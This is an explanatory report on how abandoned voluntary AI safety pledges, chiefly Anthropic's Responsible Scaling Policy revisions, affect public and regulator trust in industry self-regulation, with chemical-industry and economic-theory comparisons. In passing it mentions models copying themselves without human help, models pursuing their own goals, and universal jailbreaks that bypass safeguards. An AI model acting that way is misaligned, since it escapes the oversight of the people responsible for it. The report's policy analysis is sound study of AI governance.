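# How abandoned voluntary pledges change trust in industry self-regulation of AI

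## What counts as abandoning a pledge, and what trust in self-regulation means

On 24 February 2026, the AI company Anthropic removed from its safety policy a promise to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The news outlet Semafor reported this as a dropped pledge, while Anthropic (2026) presented the new text as the latest revision of a "living document".

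A voluntary pledge is a public promise by a company about its own conduct that no law requires it to make. Such pledges are the main part of self-regulation, in which companies, alone or together, write and apply the rules for their own conduct. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, names the threat of government regulation as the most obvious practical reason for companies to offer them, and adds boycotts, lawsuits and protests. Legislators may hold back while an industry appears to be policing itself, but this arrangement works only as long as other people believe the promises. People disagree about whether the public and regulators become less willing to let an industry govern itself after a company visibly breaks a pledge, and some of the disagreement comes from using the same words for different things.

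### Five kinds of defection

A defection is a company's departure from a pledge or program. It can take any of these forms:

- Quiet non-compliance. The company keeps its name on the pledge and does not do what it promised, like the chemical firms that, in Lenox's account, joined their industry's Responsible Care program without making the effort to meet its standards.
- Letting a target lapse. The Consumer Goods Forum, an association of large retailers and manufacturers, resolved in 2010 to help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020, and the year came and went with the target unmet.
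- Rewriting the text, as Anthropic did.
- Announced withdrawal. One company left the Canadian chemical producers' association because it disagreed with the advertising for Responsible Care, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*.
- Refusal to join. Several members of the same association balked at signing its statement of principles in the early 1980s, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might hold them to it after an accident.

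Outsiders can usually see when a company withdraws or rewrites its pledge, because it usually has to do so in public, but quiet non-compliance can go unnoticed for years. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that in the early years of the American program, only a hired consultant knew how much progress each member had made. Non-compliance can also turn into withdrawal. When the American association began pressing its laggards in 1996, some of them reportedly resigned.

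Refusal to join fits the definition least well, since a company that never signed has broken no promise. It belongs on the list because companies that refuse share in any goodwill the program earns for the industry but pay none of its costs. Lenox calls them free riders. Refusals also limit coverage, the share of an industry's companies that take part. Nash found that only about a third of the members of the American textile manufacturers' association adopted its environmental code.

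People argue most about whether rewriting a pledge counts as abandoning it. Anthropic had always planned to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy, and a footnote in earlier versions allowed it to loosen its safeguards in some circumstances if competitors lacked similar ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, conclude that the old commitments were therefore conditional in principle, though they acknowledge that others read the pause commitment as stronger. They also write that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it, and that some people lost trust as a result. Because trust depends more on what people understood the promise to be than on the footnote, the revision counts here as abandoning the pledge, though a lawyer might disagree.

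### Four objects of trust

Headlines about "trust in AI" conflate at least four things: trust in one company, trust in the industry, trust in self-regulation, and support for new law. The polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 US adults about all four in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, Anthropic and the US government were then in open conflict over the safety of a new model.

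| Object | What Verasight asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Whom do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe? | Anthropic 14%, US government 30%, not familiar enough 56% |
| The industry | Do AI companies do more good or more harm? | More good 27%, about equal 37%, more harm 37% |
| Self-regulation | Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes? | Companies 15%, government 49%, not sure 35% |
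| New law | Should the most powerful systems need independent review before deployment? | Support 89% |

More than a quarter of these adults thought AI companies did more good than harm, but barely one in seven would have given the companies the final say. Some people evidently like what an industry makes without wanting it to write its own rules.

The four can also move separately over time. In tracking data that Laughlin (2026) published in *The AI Trust Report* for the polling company Morning Consult, Anthropic's net trust (the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) rose by 1.4 points between April 2025 and April 2026. The average for ten leading AI brands fell from about 12 in October 2025 to 8.5 in April 2026. The Anthropic figure needs care because 73% of Americans had no opinion of the company in the spring of 2026. The ten-brand average also needs care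 because it combines scores for single brands rather than measuring trust in the industry as a whole. When Morning Consult asked directly whether AI companies could be trusted to use AI responsibly, the net score was −14.

Even trust in one company has more than one part. In a reputation ranking that Axios (2026) published in May, three months after the revision, Anthropic stood 15th among the 100 most visible brands in America and OpenAI 68th. Earlier that year, Anthropic had also refused the Trump administration's demand to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Publicity from that refusal may have hidden any damage from dropping the pledge, so the high ranking does not show that the damage was small. In August, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), more than three in four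 young Americans told another pollster that they did not trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with AI. Because the respondents and the question had both changed, the two results do not show that trust in Anthropic fell.

The polls give little reason to treat support for new law as the opposite of trust in companies, as is often done. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans that YouGov carried out in November and December 2025, before the revision. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and 71% wanted the government involved, which fits the common view. But only 20% trusted the federal government to make those decisions, so many people wanted government involvement without much faith in it. People who used AI every day, at work and at home, trusted the companies more than other respondents did but wanted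 government involvement just as much (74%).

Answers about confidence show the same separation. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* draws on a survey that ended the day before Anthropic's revision. In that survey, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59% in 2024, according to Pew's chart data, and the same in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Later that year, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 86% supported making the companies meet independent safety standards.

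Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) records a drop from 31% to 27% in the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly. "Businesses" includes any employer or shop with a chatbot, so the figure doesn't specifically measure trust in the companies that build the models. Support for government regulation also doesn't necessarily mean distrust of self-regulation, because people may want both. In other research, Gallup found majorities in favor of government regulation of AI and of companies collaborating on shared rules.

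Public Citizen, an advocacy group, lists an August 2023 poll in which 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, and 56% would have supported a federal agency to regulate AI. Trust in self-regulation was therefore already very low when Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, which leaves limited room for the abandonment of that pledge to lower trust further. There is no comparable series of polls for regulators, so their trust has to be inferred from whether they leave a voluntary program alone, add to it or replace it.

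### The comparison cases

AI pledges are only a few years old, so most of the relevant experience comes from other industries. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's set of safety and environmental codes, has the longest record. It began in Canada in 1979 with a one-page statement of good intentions. Dow Canada then measured opinion around its plants and found that people within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, while people farther away judged Dow by their image of the whole industry. Good conduct at Dow's plants could therefore do little for its reputation farther away. Companies have a shared reputation in this sense when outsiders cannot easily tell them apart. AI companies may be in a similar position, since most respondents to Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) did not know enough about the firms to distinguish them.

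In 1984 a chemical release at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. That year the Canadian association required its members to commit to the statement, and the American association, now called the American Chemistry Council, followed with its own program in 1989. Its polling had shown that much of the public thought the industry had no self-control and did not listen. The companies wanted to win back public trust by behaving better and to head off stricter regulation. Nash hypothesizes that codes of this sort serve mainly to head off regulation.

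A certification scheme lets a company use a label or claim once an assessor finds that it meets a published standard. The Forest Stewardship Council, founded in 1993, sets a standard for managing forests, and an accredited auditing firm inspects a company's forest and issues a certificate if the company meets the standard. The auditor returns every year and can suspend the certificate. A certified company therefore has something to lose if it stops complying, which is often not true of a company that has only made a pledge. The weakness of these schemes is that the company normally chooses and pays its auditor.

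Greenwashing is presenting a product or company as environmentally better than it is, and it becomes a scandal when someone exposes the difference. In September 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars it had advertised as clean with software that ran the emission controls fully only during laboratory tests. The case is closer to quiet non-compliance than to an open revision, because Volkswagen deceived people about what its cars did, whereas Anthropic announced a change in what it would do.

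### Kinds of evidence

Experiments come closest to showing cause. In its June survey, Verasight asked about a bill that would make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. It told a random half of the respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed the bill and told the rest only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with the name and 69% without it. Because the split was random, only the name or sampling error can explain the gap, and with about 850 people in each half, sampling error could account for most of it. A researcher could test the effect of an abandoned pledge in the same way, by telling only half the respondents about it. The test would not show whether people would have come across the news on their own, or whether they would still care a month later.

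Share-price studies compare a company's returns around an event with the returns expected from the market's movement. They can pick up spillover, the harm or benefit that one company's conduct brings to others in its industry. Lenox notes that other chemical companies' shares also fell after Bhopal. But investors were guessing at future profits. They may have expected new regulation, more lawsuits or an accident at another plant, and researchers cannot distinguish these from a loss of public trust by price alone.

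Pollution data are the best check on whether members of a program kept their promises, because they measure conduct. However, it is difficult to tell how much of a change in emissions the program caused. Members of the Canadian association cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999. Moffet and colleagues point out that compulsory reporting, a government program and legal limits on certain chemicals all contributed, so the reduction cannot be attributed to Responsible Care alone. Emissions data also don't measure what the public believed.

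Polls measure belief and can track it over the years if they repeat the same question, but they are poor at explaining why it changed. Laughlin links the downturn in trust in AI brands to news in late 2025 about layoffs, deepfakes, and mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots. Trust was already falling when Anthropic revised its policy, so someone who simply compared polls from before and after February 2026 would wrongly attribute some of that earlier decline to the revision.

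Case histories, such as those by Nash and by Moffet and colleagues, give the order of events and often managers' reasons for acting. They are probably the only way to learn why a company resigned from a program or an association tightened its rules. But they lack a comparison, because nobody can observe the chemical industry of the 1990s without Responsible Care.

Most of this evidence concerns accidents, scandals or partial participation, and very little concerns the withdrawal of a pledge. The difference could matter a good deal. The Bhopal disaster killed thousands, and people did not need to know of any promise to be angry. When a company withdraws a pledge, any harm lies in the future, and people can object only if they know about the pledge. Applying the older findings to AI pledges means assuming that people react to a broken promise somewhat as they react to an injury, and that assumption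 needs testing.

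## Which AI safety pledges have been abandoned, weakened or left unmet

Researchers need to know which AI pledges companies have broken before they can test how people react. There is little record of this for most companies. Anthropic's record is by far the most complete, because it numbers and dates each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, keeps the old versions online and lists what it changed. This can make Anthropic look like the industry's worst offender, though it may only be the easiest company to check.

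### The 2023 promise to pause

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Higher levels were for more dangerous models and required stricter safeguards. Anthropic put its own models of the time at ASL-2, because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but added little to what someone could find with a search engine. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help.

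Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to apply the safeguards for their safety level. It would test for abilities at the next safety level every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods as well as more computing. It designed the tests to give an early warning, with a sixfold margin, so that it could stop training before a model became dangerous. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop and investigate. If it confirmed the danger, it would not resume until it had defined the next level and put that level's security measures in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

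Anthropic described this promise more strongly in some places than in others. Its announcement of the policy said that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause. But in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Readers who took it to be the central promise therefore understood it much as Anthropic did.

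Under version 1.0, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and not because of ordinary competition. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. In a footnote on how it measured risk, Anthropic explained that other companies having dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because that reasoning could lead to a "race to the bottom".

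### Version 2 and its escape clause

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published the shortfalls. It reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, that some of them lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that it had not designed the tests in one area to provide the required sixfold margin. It had also changed some autonomy tests without updating the policy, though the policy arguably required an update. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models appreciably less safe. Outsiders would probably never have noticed the three-day delay if the company had not disclosed it. Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the rules. It doubled the interval to six months, on the grounds that the old deadline led to rushed work, and dropped the requirement for a sixfold margin.

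Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, restated the company's promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards in place. The procedure was more flexible than the promise. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not supply at once, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those were not possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete its weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run it). It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable. Anthropic expected to need such steps only rarely.

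An escape clause in footnote 18 of Anthropic's policy applies if a competitor passes, or is about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangers the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

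The exception in version 2.0 was much wider than the one in version 1.0. It covered any careless competitor instead of a rogue state, and it relied on the same comparison with other companies' models that Anthropic had rejected a year earlier. Anthropic's eleven-item list of the most notable changes in version 2.0 does not mention the wider exception. People who now argue that the pause was always conditional are right about the text from October 2024 onward, but their argument is weaker for the first thirteen months.

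### The dispute over ASL-4

In 2023, Anthropic also promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that the next set of rules would always be ready before the company needed it. The wording of this promise varied. In the detailed text, Anthropic committed to specify the abilities that would make a model ASL-4, and the tests that would warn of them, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. In the announcement, it committed to write the ASL-4 safeguards themselves before reaching ASL-3.

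Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1 of its policy, on 31 March 2025. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeping it would have added unnecessary complexity, because dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive in discrete levels. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On its public updates page, it called the changes minor and mentioned the new promise but not the old one.

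In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3 safeguards. The same day, the online publication Obsolete reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had never publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After publication, Anthropic said instead that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete added this response to the article but noted that the original promise had also covered warning-sign evaluations, which the current policy lacked.

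Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on which wording is applied. Anthropic had defined the thresholds and told reporters and the public that it had ruled out Opus 4 needing the ASL-4 standard, but it had not written the safeguards. In February 2026, it acknowledged that it had left ASL-4 and the levels above it "largely undefined". Anthropic had removed the promise in March, before releasing Opus 4, so it broke no rule in force on the day of the release, though it may have begun training the model before the removal. Anyone who had read only the 2023 policy would still reasonably have expected more than Anthropic delivered.

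Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard that spring. The standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, and it had covered all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and every insider compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that large numbers of people were more likely to gain access to an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably bypasses a model's safeguards, than through theft, and that few employees were capable of stealing one anyway. The change came in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet the standard, so it looks as if the company weakened the standard in order to comply, but nobody has shown that it would have failed under the old wording.

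Obsolete raised another possible lapse, involving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable and consults on changes to the policy. TIME had reported, citing Anthropic's general counsel and incorporation documents, that the trust would appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024. In May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors. This suggests a lapse, but only weakly, because the number of directors doesn't show how many the trust had chosen.

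### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the day it took effect. Two weeks earlier, the company had reported that it was finding it harder to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have obliged the company to publish an "affirmative case", an argument that it had identified and reduced the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and the obligation. Anthropic acknowledged that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels.

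Along with the promise to pause, Anthropic removed the series of future safety levels. Its promise to protect its model weights against theft by most states became one of a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will follow only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund also found that Anthropic had removed nuclear and radiological weapons and cyberattacks from its list of risks without giving a reason. The existing ASL-3 safeguards stayed in place.

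Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that he did not think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Anthropic added that tests of dangerous abilities had proved too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but a longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials finished, more powerful models were available. The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged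 the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it wrote that it had rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals pressed on, had "not yet arisen". So Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before the promise was tested, without having invoked footnote 18 or continued past a point where the old policy required a pause.

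Version 3.0 contains narrower commitments to delay, which depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
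| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers a close race in which some of the leading companies are careless, which is the reason Anthropic gave for the rewrite. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether the situations in the table apply.

Version 3.0 calls for more disclosure from Anthropic than before, through two new kinds of publication, but binds the company to do less. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets itself public goals, which it calls non-binding, and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it went ahead with them. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a model that can automate AI research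 and the public version leaves out important information.

### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, was still the latest on its website in early December. Some revisions made the policy stricter. In April the company gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to order an external review of a Risk Report and to veto the choice of reviewers. Responding to readers who had asked whether it might still pause, Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider" pausing even where nothing in the policy requires it to. Nobody could show that the company had broken this statement, because it only describes an attitude.

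Other revisions loosened the new promises. In February, Anthropic had promised to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. By July it had reduced this to at least 200 employees, because some of the information was too sensitive for a growing company to circulate so widely. It also narrowed the definition of automated AI research. Under version 3.4, AI tools that dramatically speed up progress do not cross the threshold if other obstacles slow it down enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic admits that the threshold is hard to define, but the same definition determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when the commitments to delay apply, so narrowing it postpones both.

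Anthropic has so far met several of its new goals. It published an initial Risk Report with version 3.0 and another, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, almost three months ahead of its target. Anthropic set that goal itself and was also the one to judge whether it had been met.

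On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause had covered training as well as release, so this met only part of it. But the company did this nine months after dropping the pledge, which makes it harder to argue that it rewrote the policy simply to avoid ever having to stop.

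### OpenAI, Google and the White House commitments

Much less is on record about other companies. Williams and Freund count eleven besides Anthropic that have adopted a similar framework. Such frameworks are the core of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit. Adopting one fulfils part of those commitments, but the count doesn't show whether the companies follow their frameworks.

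Obsolete described two incidents from spring 2025 as part of an apparent rise in corner-cutting and broken promises. Google DeepMind released its flagship model weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and the first report, in April, contained few details. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had cut its time for safety testing from months to days. Neither company clearly broke a pledge. Both had promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models and report publicly on their capabilities and safety, and Google did publish a report and OpenAI did still test its models. Critics can fairly say that the companies ignored the purpose of what they had signed, even if they kept to its terms.

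The White House commitments are the only AI pledges in this record on which researchers have compared many companies by one standard. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments cover areas such as testing, sharing information about risks, securing model weights and labelling AI-generated images and sound. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of the commitments to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then checked each company against each indicator, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored one if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and zero if they did not or if the researchers found no documents. Two people separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and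 agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

In the published version, Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, Anthropic had 80%, and Apple was last with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the three indicators in this area, and no company met all three. Only Anthropic had disclosed a program against insider threats, and it narrowed that part of its security a few months later.

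The 11 zeros are weak evidence of how many companies broke the commitment on security, because the scores measure disclosure and a zero may mean only that a company published nothing. As Wang and colleagues point out, the signatories had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and a company has good reason not to tell potential thieves how it protects its model weights. Some of the 16 companies hardly develop models, so they may have had few weights to secure.

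Public reporting is different because the signatories promised to publish. OpenAI, which had the best overall score, scored zero on reporting its flagship model's limitations and zero on reporting the model's appropriate uses. If the researchers searched thoroughly, those zeros are strong evidence that OpenAI broke its promise.

The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their pledges. Fourteen companies got full marks on labelling AI-generated images and sound, many because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even where a company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta's work with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers attribute much of the difficulty in scoring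 to the commitments, which were often too vague for anyone to say what would fulfil them.

### How the cases sort

| Pledge | What happened | Kind of defection | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: test every three months, with a sixfold margin | Tests three days late, margin missing in one area | Quiet non-compliance, then rewriting | Yes, though minor, by its own account |
| Anthropic: define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 | Dropped the promise in March 2025 | Rewriting | Disputed |
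| Anthropic: guard weights against most insiders | Narrowed the standard in May 2025 | Rewriting | Not shown; Anthropic calls the change minor |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Removed the promise in February 2026 | Rewriting | Disputed |
| Google: report publicly on safety | Published a thin report weeks late in 2025 | Quiet non-compliance, at most | Unclear, since the wording is vague |
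| OpenAI: report limitations and appropriate uses | No sufficient public evidence by the end of 2024 | Quiet non-compliance | Probably |
| Sixteen companies: secure model weights | No public evidence from 11 of them | Quiet non-compliance, if any | Unknown |

Unlike the Canadian chemical firm, none of these companies announced that it was leaving a program. Anthropic didn't need to, because it wrote its own policy and could change it with its board's approval. The cases that drew the most attention are changes to policies, and the companies can say they followed their own procedures for making them. The cases more likely to be breaches of rules in force are small or obscure, and the public knows about them only because Anthropic published its own lapses and a team of academics read hundreds of company documents.

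## Three views of what an abandoned pledge does to trust

Among people who knew the details of Anthropic's revision, some argued that it made every AI company's promises worth less. Others thought the company had replaced a badly designed promise with better ones, and expected little lasting harm. Research on older industries suggests a third view, that the damage depends on the rules around a pledge, such as who checks it and what happens to a company that breaks it.

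### The case that one defection damages everyone

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), by the economist Jean Tirole, was a first attempt to model how a group gets its reputation from its members. In the model, outsiders see only part of each member's past conduct, so they judge a member partly on its own record and partly on what the rest of the group has done. If outsiders saw all of that conduct, they would judge every member separately and the group's reputation would not matter. No member would gain by behaving well if outsiders saw none of it.

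In an earlier working paper with the same title, Tirole (1993) set out the model with corruption as the example. A buyer meets a new supplier in each period and offers either a valuable job or a safer, less valuable one. The valuable job earns the buyer H if the supplier is honest and D if the supplier cheats, and the safer job earns h or d, where H > h > d > D. If p is the probability that a supplier with no known offences will behave honestly, the buyer offers the valuable job only when

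p(H − h) > (1 − p)(d − D).

The left side is the expected gain from trusting an honest supplier, and the right side is the expected loss from trusting one who cheats. Some suppliers never cheat, some always do, and the rest are opportunists who cheat when it benefits them.

The same conditions can support two stable outcomes. In one, opportunists behave well, and buyers trust anyone with a clean record, which makes a clean record worth protecting. In the other, opportunists cheat, and buyers doubt even clean records, so suppliers gain nothing by being honest. Tirole imagines a single period in which the temptation is so great that every opportunist cheats. Afterwards the temptation disappears, but the cheats have spoiled their records and have less to lose by cheating again. New suppliers have done nothing wrong, but buyers suspect them too because they can't tell how long a supplier has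 been in business. A newcomer who expects this suspicion to last long enough does better by cheating at once than by waiting for trust, and the next newcomers then meet the same suspicion. Tirole calls this the "original sin of their elders". In his example, a one-period crackdown does not restore trust, though he says he has no general proof that trust falls faster than it recovers.

A legislator deciding whether to leave AI companies alone or supervise them is in much the same position as the buyer. After enough broken pledges, the legislator would not trust even a careful new company's pledge, and the company would have little reason to keep it. But in Tirole's model, the lasting damage comes from a shock in which all the opportunists cheat at once. One company's broken pledge could cause the same damage only if it changed how other companies behave, or at least how outsiders expect them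 to behave.

Tirole wrote about individuals within a group. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett extended the idea to companies, and said that those in the same industry share a "reputation commons". A commons is a resource, such as a fishery, that many people use and any of them can damage. Barnett and King explain in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that a reputation commons arises when one company's actions change how observers judge the others.

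A commons of this kind encourages the free riding that Lenox describes. Neeman, Öry and Yu (2017), in *The Benefit of Collective Reputation*, found a similar problem in a model of two firms that sell under one brand. When customers could not tell the firms apart, each firm had a reason to rely on the other's investment in quality, and a good reputation became harder to establish in the long run. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine producers, describes industry reputation as increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning its quality depends on the worst contributor. If that is right, careful AI companies cannot make up for the damage a careless one does to the industry's reputation.

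Companies can also suffer for a rival's conduct even when nobody thinks any worse of them. Barnett and King note that regulators often apply one rule to a whole industry because it is easier to administer or because they cannot tell who is at fault. The US government could not tell which chemical producers had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged them all a cleanup fee. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the founding chairman of the nuclear industry's own safety institute said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

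Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, apply similar reasoning to Anthropic. Both say that people had relied on the company's promises, and that a company should answer for breaking its word even when it has good reasons. Neither argues that Anthropic should have paused merely because it had promised to. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thanks the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises.

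Their evidence that people relied on the pledge is fairly strong. Habryka reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company the way Ulysses was tied to the mast to keep him from steering toward the Sirens. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.

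The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh added that Anthropic had used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, and that he and many colleagues had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, which he called poor judgement. But he disputed the point about regulation. He thought the early commitments were meant to show that such rules worked, so that governments could write them into law.

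Mowshowitz expects most of the harm to fall on future agreements, both between companies and with governments. He asks why any other company should make a costly promise if the one best known for caution can't keep its own. Much of the work on testing AI models for dangerous abilities assumed that a bad result would make a company stop. He concludes that people can no longer count on this, and that Anthropic's reasoning about competition will encourage companies that never wanted to slow down. He also sees a pattern, because employees had earlier led people to believe that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and then it did. When staff began calling the company "committed" to parts of the new policy, Habryka objected to the word, and Mowshowitz suggested "intending" instead.

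These accounts come from a small circle of people who know Anthropic's staff. They are good evidence that some people relied on the pledge, but much weaker evidence that coordination has become harder. Mowshowitz, writing five weeks after the revision, named no company or government that had refused an agreement because of it. He has promised that if Anthropic pauses for an extended period at a significant cost to itself, he will publicly admit he was wrong about how readily it will use its rivals as an excuse to press ahead. The halt to general releases that Anthropic began in November might qualify, depending on how long it lasts.

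### The case for open revision

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. He is therefore defending his own work, but he also saw how the old promises worked inside the company, which most of the critics did not.

Karnofsky argues that a binding promise makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing only if the people who wrote it foresaw the situation correctly. Otherwise it makes it harder to do the right thing, and in AI the situation changes quickly. Security is one of his examples. Anthropic's old policy led it to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights, partly by limiting how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks that was a reasonable bet, but he worries that it drew effort away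 from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

The higher safety levels worried Karnofsky more. People generally understood them to require protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without stopping development, possibly for years, or doing something nearly equivalent. The staff could gamble on long shots, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would come late. He contrasts this with the goal of making models resist jailbreaks for certain dangerous uses, which was difficult but achievable. He believes that Anthropic would not have got as far on that goal without a public policy that made many departments work on it.

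Karnofsky also argues that the promise to pause distorted the company's judgement of risk. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required it to stop or slow down alone. He says this created enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he would rather its assessors didn't work under that pressure. If he is right, removing the requirement should make Anthropic's Risk Reports more honest.

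Karnofsky also does not think a pause would necessarily have alerted anyone. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where a company that paused would look alarmist and its competitors would carry on.

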